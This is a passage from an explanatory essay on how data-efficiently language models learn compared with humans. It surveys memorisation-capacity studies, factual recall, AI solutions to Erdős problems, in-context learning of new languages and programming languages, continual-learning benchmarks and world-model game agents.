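The LessWrong post accepts the formula but still treats size as part of the explanation. An animal can grow more synapses if it can find the food to run them, but it can't live a thousand lifetimes to collect more data. Evolution would therefore have favoured an enormous network trained on very little data, which would be a bad choice for a company trying to get the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget. The post describes the brain as sparse and massively over-parameterised, with a learning procedure tuned for those conditions. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and that learning procedure might be why. If so, human-like learning would require both a huge network and a learning procedure suited to training it on little data.

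Gwern has a more specific proposal for that procedure. He thinks brains learn quickly because they are very large networks that make big adjustments in response to a small, varied set of experiences. Such networks would perform badly for most of training and then settle on solutions that generalise well, without memorising much. He suggests testing this by training models of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall, and giving them hard arithmetic and deliberately misleading images. He calls the idea speculative. Developers have had little reason to try it while more text was available.

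The evidence from biology is mixed. Gwern argues that neuroscientists have found no major new ingredient in the human brain, which looks increasingly like a scaled-up primate brain. This supports the view that size matters. But he also notes that children can lose a hemisphere early in life and recover surprisingly well, that differences in brain volume between people have only a small effect on intelligence, and that ravens and parrots do remarkable things with tiny brains.

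The Chinchilla formula alone can't settle this. For a network with 100 trillion parameters, trained on as many words as a person encounters, it predicts that losing half the parameters would make almost no difference, which fits the evidence from children with one hemisphere. But it predicts the same for losing two thirds, and chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, do not learn to talk even when people raise them. Either something other than brain size explains why chimpanzees don't learn to talk, or size matters much more in brains than in the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

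Byrnes agrees that the size explanation is coherent, since it would explain both why people learn fast and why today's smaller models don't match them. He rejects it because he thinks brains and language models are different kinds of learner. People keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. He also thinks that people plan with a learned model of the world, that they don't imitate as directly as a model learning to reproduce text, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Size may still matter, because a brain could need both a different algorithm and 100 trillion synapses. But these differences make it risky to assume that a language model with as many parameters as a person has synapses would learn like a person.

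## Does needing trillions of tokens show that a model memorises?

Needing trillions of tokens does not show that a model memorises, because a model that learned rules slowly would also need a lot of data. Evidence of memorisation has to come from what models store and what they can do. "Memorise" covers two abilities that behave quite differently.

Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training passage word for word. A model that relied on it would do well on text from its training set and badly on anything else. Factual recall means storing a fact but not necessarily any passage that states it, as when a model gives the year a museum opened in a sentence nobody has written before. The year can't be worked out from a rule, so the model's success should depend on how often the training text mentions the museum. Generalisation means getting new cases right by using something that many cases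 have in common. A model that has learned to add should do about as well on two numbers that never appeared together in its training text as on familiar pairs.

People do all of these things too, and memorising facts, as historians do with dates, isn't considered a fault. Critics must therefore be claiming that models store particular cases where a person would have learned a rule.

### How much a model can store

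Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the room available. They treat memorisation as compression. If a model gives a passage $x$ the probability $p(x)$, a computer can use that model to encode the passage in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents what general patterns alone would predict:

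$$\text{memorised bits} = \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\,p_{\text{model}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

If a passage takes 250 bits to encode with the reference model and 100 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. This definition avoids the common mistake of treating a correct answer as proof of memorisation. A model that correctly completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have stored the answer or worked it out. If the reference model can also produce the answer, the formula counts nothing as memorised.

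To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences that offered nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a list of 2,048, so it held 704 bits of information (11 per token) that no pattern could compress. As the number of sequences grew, the number of bits the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Using 32 bits of memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

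At 3.6 bits each, the 8 billion parameters of the smallest Llama 3.1 could store 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at about four bits of information each, come to 7.5 terabytes. The model has room for about one part in two thousand. The same calculation gives very different answers for other models:

| Model and training text | Room in the model | Information in the text | Share it could store |
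|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 gigabytes | 7.5 terabytes | 0.05% |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 182 gigabytes | 7.5 terabytes | 2.4% |
| 5 trillion parameters (Patel's guess), 40 trillion tokens | 2.3 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 11% |
| Small GPT-2, 29 million words | 56 megabytes | 19 megabytes | All of it, 3 times over |
| 8 billion parameters, an adult's 200 million words | 3.6 gigabytes | 130 megabytes | All of it, 28 times over |

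The capacity argument is therefore much stronger for small models than for the largest ones, which might be able to store a tenth of their training data if they stored nothing else. It also relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the random-data experiment had 20 million parameters.

Other studies give different figures. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach with a different set-up and got about 0.8 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think such estimates are too low because the models were trained too briefly and with poorly chosen settings. They showed small networks each fact up to 40,000 times and found that, from 45 to about 50,000 facts, the width a network needs grows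 only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But that result leaves out the table that holds a separate row of numbers for every person, place or relation, and this table grows with the number of facts.

The 8-billion-parameter model still can't store its whole corpus. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information, so the whole model can hold at most 16 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of the 7.5 terabytes. The practical limit for isolated facts is probably far lower. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge, such as grammar, crowds them out.

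### When the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, which does contain patterns. With small training sets, the models memorised much of what they read. Loss on new text rose as the set approached a model's capacity. Once the set exceeded that capacity, loss fell quickly and the model memorised less of each passage. They suggest this may be because a network that can no longer store every passage separately has to reuse the same parameters for patterns that many passages share, and those patterns also help with new text.

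Researchers tried to extract training text by giving a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether it continued the passage correctly. With very small training sets, this worked for every passage. With large ones, it worked about as often as it did for passages the model had never seen, so the successes came from predictable text. Larger training sets also made it hard to tell whether a given passage had been used in training. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a standard test for this scored 0.96 with a small training set and 0.55 with one nine times larger, where guessing would score 0.5.

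Needing a lot of data is partly evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model can most easily memorise its whole training set when that set is small. The small GPT-2 that Feng and colleagues trained on 29 million words of conversation had enough capacity to store all of them, whereas Llama was trained on far too much text to memorise it all. A brain-sized network trained on only as many words as a person encounters could also store every one, so its designers would need something other than limited capacity to make it generalise.

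The reversal is only partial because it concerns averages. There is still room in 3.6 gigabytes for about 7 billion tokens of ordinary text, as much language as 28 adults have taken in. The answer key to a multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions and four options per question takes only 3.5 kilobytes. A model can therefore store almost none of its corpus and still have memorised the test someone uses to show how well it reasons.

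Morris and colleagues also carefully removed duplicates, which are common on the web. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) recounts Carlini and colleagues' findings that models memorise a sequence more readily the more often it appears in training, and that larger models memorise more. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost in full. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most books. The exceptions are famous works, which are widely copied and quoted online.

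### Facts that need many mentions

Critics have a stronger case about factual knowledge. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), by Kandpal and colleagues, searched training corpora for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they would have had to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions that few training documents supported. Giving the model a relevant document to consult reduced the problem.

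Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the number of mentions directly. As Basareh and colleagues summarise the experiment, models trained on each invented fact 1,000 times stored 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on it 100 times stored half as much. This shows that how much of its capacity a model uses depends on repetition. It doesn't show that a model needs a thousand mentions to recall one fact, because these models were being filled to capacity. A person usually needs to hear only once or twice that a colleague has moved to Lisbon to remember it.

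*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) questions whether there is a clear point at which a model has learned a fact, so it measures how recall changes with the number of encounters. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model at intervals during pretraining and found that it recalled frequent facts better and kept forgetting some facts as it learned others. Some repetition may therefore be needed just to replace what later training overwrites. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) nevertheless reports a positive association between facts that occur exactly once in the training data and models' success at scientific discovery, though this doesn't show that the models can recall those facts.

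The need for repetition could explain much of the demand for text. Suppose a model needs $n$ mentions to recall a fact reliably, and the fact comes up once in every $M$ tokens. It then needs about

$$D = nM$$

tokens of ordinary text. With $n = 100$, a fact that comes up once in ten billion tokens requires a trillion tokens, and a fact ten times rarer requires ten trillion. Agreement between subject and verb comes up in nearly every sentence, so a hundred examples fit on a few pages. Most of what the web contains is rare, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out, so there is always another layer of obscure facts for a larger corpus to bring within reach.

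If most of the trillions of tokens go towards learning facts that no child learns, such as obscure dates and minor officials, the comparison with a child overstates how much data the model needs to talk and reason. The BabyLM results partly fit this, since models trained on 100 million words came close to human judgements of grammar. But those models lacked everyday knowledge about doors and turning left, so rare facts can't be the whole explanation.

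### Separating facts from reasoning

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computation, looking for the best balance between model size and data at each level. The best balance for answering factual questions was a larger model and less text than for writing code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. This is the opposite of what we might expect if rare facts drove the demand for data.

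About 58 percent of their training documents were rich in facts and only 20 percent contained code, so there might have been too few examples of code. They checked this by varying the proportions. Adding more code shifted the best balance for code towards larger models, but at equal proportions facts still needed more parameters than code. They attribute this to facts being harder to compress.

This is evidence against the idea that reasoning takes little text to learn and facts take a lot, but it doesn't refute it. The experiment measures the best way to divide a fixed budget, not how much text each skill needs to reach a given standard. A skill that needs relatively more parameters can still need an enormous corpus. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because programmers have to remember many function names. And the comparison at equal proportions used only the smallest budget.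 Nobody yet knows what share of a frontier model's corpus goes towards learning facts.

Li, who estimates the size of closed models by testing their recall of obscure facts, also compared 100 open models by release date. At a given size, newer models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones. But on reasoning tests, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. If models reasoned by looking up stored solutions, the storage limit that held back their factual recall should have held back their reasoning too. Part of the improvement may still come from stored test answers, which take up very little room.

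Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how training documents influence a model's answers. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each, such as finding the slope of a line. For each answer, they estimated how much its probability would have changed without a particular training document, and ranked five million documents by that influence.

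The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the five million documents. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do the kind of calculation required, in formulas or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to different questions of the same kind. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

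One would expect this from a model that has learned a method. But the calculations were easy, and Ruis and colleagues chose kinds that the models already got right at least 80 percent of the time. The models applied a method to new numbers, but the experiment did not test whether they could apply it to a different kind of problem. The five million documents were also only a sample of the training text, and the estimates of influence rely on many approximations.

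### Common problems and rare ones

A learned method can work better on common problems than on rare ones. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic problems to models whose training text is public and counted how often each number appeared in that text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It correctly decoded 51 percent of messages that were likely sequences of words and 13 percent of those that were unlikely, although the decoding steps are the same.

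These models could often extend a method to rare cases, but less reliably than to common ones. That puts them between a lookup table, which would fail on every unfamiliar case, and a cleanly learned rule, which would work equally well on all of them. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and training for longer chains of reasoning has helped. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 did much better on rare versions of familiar tasks, though it still did best on common ones.

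If Patel's account of recent progress is right, we should expect this unevenness. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes today's models as "some Frankenstein's monster, with a billion grafts" of examples. A model built that way should do well on tasks close to its examples and worse on tasks further away. But a good score on a familiar kind of test can't show how far from its examples a model can still do well, because developers have no practical way to keep every published test out of trillions of training tokens.

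### Problems nobody had solved

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by using problems that nobody has solved yet. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in the published literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of those papers.

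In May 2026, OpenAI announced a result without this flaw. An internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. But companies announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much help mathematicians gave.

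*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides stronger evidence for such claims. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

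Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with larger budgets, in which Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over 220,000 dollars. One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns how large the biggest number must be in a set of $n$ whole numbers if every selection from the set has a different total. The powers of two, up to $2^{n-1}$, are one such set. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that no set could improve on them by more than a constant factor.

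Another problem concerns networks of points in which every small part can almost be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might still need infinitely many colours as a whole, however strictly "almost" is defined. Astra proved that if it is defined strictly enough, three colours are always enough. Astra solved the problem in all six attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six.

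Recall is an unlikely explanation for these results. No solution was known in August 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), no model that it had evaluated by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. An overlooked paper could have contained a solution, as in the GPT-5 episode, but that is much less likely for problems that specialists have worked on for decades. Repeating the prevailing opinion wouldn't have helped either, since Erdős had expected the opposite in both cases. A model that had stored one proof would probably not produce three different ones. According to the same page, 17 of the 68 problems now have solutions, many from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October.

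A second project, First Proof, avoided the need for famous open problems by using ones that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, four AI systems tried the 10 problems in the latest round, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade to solutions for 7 of them.

A critic can still argue that the models depend heavily on similar problems in their training data. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often recombine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum with copying a published solution at one end and new combinations of known results towards the other. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only a routine variation on a standard method. Bloom makes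 an exception for a few, including the 1946 conjecture. He expects solutions to his 68 problems to contain important new ideas, but says experts need time to judge.

The results are even weaker evidence about how quickly models learn. A model may have read more mathematics than any mathematician could, and developers can create many training problems because Lean checks practice proofs automatically. Success here may not carry over to fields where answers can't be checked so easily. The low score isn't evidence of memorisation either, because most professional mathematicians would solve none of the 68 problems in three days, and a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

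Companies could do much to settle how far the solutions rest on similar problems. Ruis and colleagues' method could, in principle, show which training documents most influenced a proof, but it requires the model's parameters and its training text, and outsiders have neither for Astra. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained that the companies keep the details of new results secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

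## How much data does a trained model need for a new skill?

Solving Erdős's problems shows what a model can do after training, but not how much data it would need to learn a new skill. The fair comparison for that is between the trained model and an educated adult. Evolution and early childhood explain less of any difference between these two, because the model has also had a long preparation and has read far more than the adult.

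### The cost of adding a skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the example of learning a new programming language. A trained model needs worked examples from hundreds of experts and many attempts at each exercise, but an educated person can learn the language without either.

The examples and the attempts are different kinds of cost. Examples are data in the ordinary sense, because somebody outside the model has to supply them. The model produces the attempts itself, so they mainly cost computation. GRPO, a common training method, scores a group of attempts at the same exercise and compares each score with the group's average:

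$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the exercise. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ gets at least one success in $G$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is less than 1 percent in a group of 8 attempts and 63 percent in a group of 1,000. The experts' examples help by raising $p$. A student can often learn something from an exercise she never solves, because she can see which step went wrong.

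Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, described the same laborious process in his newsletter, The Batch (2025). To improve a model's grasp of one programming language or a niche in finance, researchers find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach web browsing, they build many simulated environments for the model to practise in. Ng thinks people generalise much more widely from much less data, but he expects this piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

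The same issue of the newsletter describes an exception. Connecting a language model to a new kind of data, such as X-rays, usually takes thousands to millions of examples paired with text. SEMI, a method developed by Osman Batur İnce and colleagues, can do it with 32. They first trained a connecting network on large collections of captioned images, audio and video, then trained a second network to adapt the first to unfamiliar kinds of data. With 32 captioned astronomical images, SEMI scored 215 on a measure of caption quality, and the next-best method scored 105. Like an educated adult, SEMI learns quickly because it has already learned many similar tasks.

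Sutskever doubts that preparation explains the human advantage. In a November 2025 interview, Patel asked him what the second of his two students had done before becoming good at competitive programming with only 100 hours of practice. Sutskever answered that such students have "it". He accepts that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and coding are too recent for that. Since people learn those well too, he suspects that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

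That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for something else, such as language and a sense of space, so a new subject may not require a new kind of learning. Sutskever's evidence about models is also partly anecdotal. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that companies design their training exercises with published tests in mind, which would explain why models did well on tests but much worse in ordinary use.

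### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning needs none of this extra training. The parameters stay fixed while a model reads its prompt, but the numbers it computes from the prompt do not. At each layer of the network, every token has a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. The network then gives token $i$ a weighted average of the values of the tokens up to that point:

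$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. A token's weight is large if its key matches the query. If a prompt pairs a foreign word with its translation and the word appears again later, the network can give most of the weight to the earlier pair and retrieve the translation. Later layers can combine several such results, for instance to work out the word order. Pretraining set the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so the model's ability to learn from a prompt comes from those trillions of tokens.

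Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, was an unusually fair test because hardly any Kalamang text is online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave several models and one person the same grammar of the language, word list and paired sentences. They scored translations with chrF, which measures how much a translation's short sequences of letters overlap with those of a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Translating from English into Kalamang, the person scored 57.0 and the best of these models scored 45.8. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that in 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, scored 59.1.

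For this one skill, a trained model needed no more data than a person did, but it may not have used the data in the same way. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock and colleagues found that models got most of the benefit from the book's translated examples and little from its explanations of grammar. They noted that they couldn't properly judge translations into Kalamang because none of them spoke it. Learning from examples alone would still be efficient here. The test's separate set of paired sentences has only about 375 entries, according to *SIEVE* (2026), a later project that used the same material.

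A newer test on Kalamang and four other languages suggests that learning from a prompt is a skill that further training can improve or damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 translation exercises in other languages. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few paired sentences and sometimes a passage of grammar. One copy learned to reproduce the correct translations, while another learned by reinforcement, with chrF as the reward.

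| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Kalamang | Average of five new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Correct translations | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 35 | 27 |

Training on correct translations worked best for the languages in the exercises but halved the average score on the new ones. Reinforcement learning made the model better at using whatever was in the prompt. The scores are far below Gemini's, but this model was much smaller and was given excerpts instead of a book.

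Translation is also a task that suits language models. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 prompts containing many kinds of new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a drone delivery system. The ten models they tested solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent, while a model that didn't receive the new material solved less than 1 percent. On tasks such as finding a law in experimental data, the average was only 11.8 percent. Models often failed because they ignored something in the prompt. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that 95.5 percent of what the answers had to contain came from the task or the supplied material, so missing information can't be the main problem. Twelve methods for making better use of the prompt helped only a little.

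These scores may understate how much the models learned. Each task has about 17 grading criteria, and a model that met each one 92 percent of the time would meet all 17 in only about 24 percent of tasks. GPT-5.1 is also nearly a year old, and several generations of models have followed it.

### A new programming language

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests Patel's own example fairly directly. It gave models 80 programming problems to solve in languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for instance, has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. These languages are rare in public code. GitHub lists about 2,000 projects for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs resemble plays, compared with 685,000 for Python.

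The best models solved every problem in Python and almost none in the rare languages, even with the full documentation in the prompt. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let models write files, run code without limit and keep their tools from one problem to the next, as programmers do. The models received no solved examples. The table shows the percentage of problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting.

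| Conditions | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback from running the code | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A full working session | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Much of the improvement on Brainfuck came from writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one Brainfuck program directly, which failed, and then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer one, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 had solved only two from documentation alone, so practice still taught it a good deal about the language itself.

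This is a serious counterexample to Patel's claim that models need a hundred professors for a new programming language. The stronger models needed only a manual, a way to run code and one session. They relied heavily on a language they already knew, as a person does when learning a second one. But the problems were easy, and weaker models did badly under the same conditions. Written advice about the generator method hardly helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64 only after it received a library of working Python tools.

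The results are similar for languages with practical uses. FORM is a language that particle physicists use for long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, models couldn't write a single valid FORM program on two of three test sets. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) studies Cangjie, a new programming language from Huawei. A model that looked things up in the documentation and tested its code as it went did better than one that had received extra training on the language.

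### After the prompt ends

The next session starts from the same parameters, so the model has to work out Brainfuck again unless somebody saved the tools or some notes. This hardly matters for a single job, but it matters a great deal for a skill that takes years to develop, because a person's first month of practice makes the second more productive.

A longer prompt postpones the problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, or about 770,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that is 385 hours of listening and reading, or about 24 days of waking hours. A new employee's first month would just about fit, if she learned only from words. The model would also have to process all that text at every step, while an experienced employee can answer a question without going back over her first month.

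Continual learning is learning that carries on from one task to the next. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, led by researchers at Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures it with six sequences of related tasks. In one, the model plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses. In another, it answers questions about an unfamiliar database whose structure keeps changing. The test compares each system with a copy of itself that forgets everything after every task.

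All twelve systems in the 2026 ranking did better with experience than without it. The top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier work left in the prompt, gained only about a quarter of the possible benefit (0.24 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable result). None of the more elaborate ways of remembering is yet clearly better than keeping everything. With Mem0, which stores and retrieves selected memories, GPT-5.4 gained more from experience than it did with a plain prompt (0.22 against 0.19), but its overall score was lower and it ranked fifth instead of second. Keeping a notepad helped Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but held back GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. There is no human score for comparison yet, though Snorkel AI is working on one for some of the tasks.

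An alternative is to train the new knowledge into the model's parameters, which *SIEVE* attempts with the Kalamang material. Doing this without harming the model's other abilities is difficult. In the experiment by Šnajdr and colleagues, ordinary training on some languages made the model worse at learning others.

Sutskever thinks this kind of learning matters most. He told Patel that a human isn't an AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the usual sense, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any profession. By that standard, a model that learns well during one session and then forgets lacks the main ability, even if its training already covered many professions.

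### Learning to drive

Patel assumes a teenager needs 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, and Sutskever assumes 10. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 20 hours is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. The table converts these distances to hours at the same speed and counts the teenager's earlier life as 16 years of 16 waking hours a day.

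| Human experience | Machine experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of driving | Waymo, 6.7 million hours | 330,000 |
| 93,000 hours awake | Waymo, 6.7 million hours | 70 |
| 93,000 hours awake | Tesla, 330 million hours | 3,600 |

Patel's remaining gap of three to four orders of magnitude fits Tesla's mileage, but the gap for Waymo's is less than two orders of magnitude. Neither mileage shows how much data the software needed. Waymo's cars could already drive when they covered most of those miles, and outsiders don't know how much of its customers' driving Tesla trained on. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, which the table leaves out.

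Self-driving cars are also held to a higher standard than new drivers. A teenager who has just passed her test is among the most dangerous drivers on the road, and no city would accept a fleet of driverless taxis that drove like her. Rare accidents take a lot of driving to encounter, so a company that wants to prevent them needs far more data than a learner needs to pass her test.

The car's computer also limits the size of the network. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has perhaps 4,700 times as many synapses as that, though it uses only some of them for driving. According to the Chinchilla formula, the smallest Llama 3.1 needed up to 166 times as much data because of its size. If a similar law holds for driving, size could account for all of the 70-fold gap but only part of Tesla's.

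Another difference, according to Sutskever, is that a learner driver can tell at once that she took a corner badly, without waiting for a score at the end of the lesson. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is in. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says they would only speed up what models can already learn without them.

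Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, but he argues that a machine with the same experience as the teenager would still fail. Suppose a general learning program spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours of driving lessons. No existing program could then drive like a person. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

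This is the strongest form of the driving argument, because it holds the data equal. It depends on companies having seriously looked for such a method, which seems likely given the money at stake. The other writer conceded in reply that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and the network would be too big for the computer in a car.

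### Practice in imagination

That program belongs to a line of research that has sharply reduced the experience machines need to learn games. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each come to about 18 years of play. It then played against copies of itself for 44 days. Twelve groups of these copies each generated about 25,000 steps a second, and each step covered about 0.369 seconds of the game:

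$$12\times25{,}000\times0.369\times(44\times86{,}400)\ \text{seconds}\;\approx\;13{,}300\ \text{years}$$

A person can become a competitive player in less than a year.

Newer programs learn a world model, a simulator that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The program can then estimate what a plan is worth without carrying it out:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat{r}_{t+k} + \gamma^{H}\,V(\hat{s}_{t+H})$$

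Here $\hat{r}_{t+k}$ is the reward predicted $k$ steps ahead, $H$ is the number of imagined steps, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V$ estimates how much reward will follow from the last imagined state, $\hat{s}_{t+H}$.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. Before each move, the program simulates several possible actions and looks further ahead along the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved model, so it learns more from each. Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with 400,000 frames of each, or just under two hours of play. It beat the human score on 15. In *Crazy Climber* it scored 112,000 to the human's 36,000, but in *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to search a city for clues, it scored 100 to the human's 70,000 or so. The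 program had to learn what everything in the game was for, including the clues, which the human player already understood.

Dreamer 4, described by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game. It built a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the simulator. When tested in the real game, it found diamonds, which takes thousands of moves in the right order, in fewer than one game in a hundred. Earlier systems that imitated human players did worse despite using 100 times as much data. The simulator learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the player's keystrokes.

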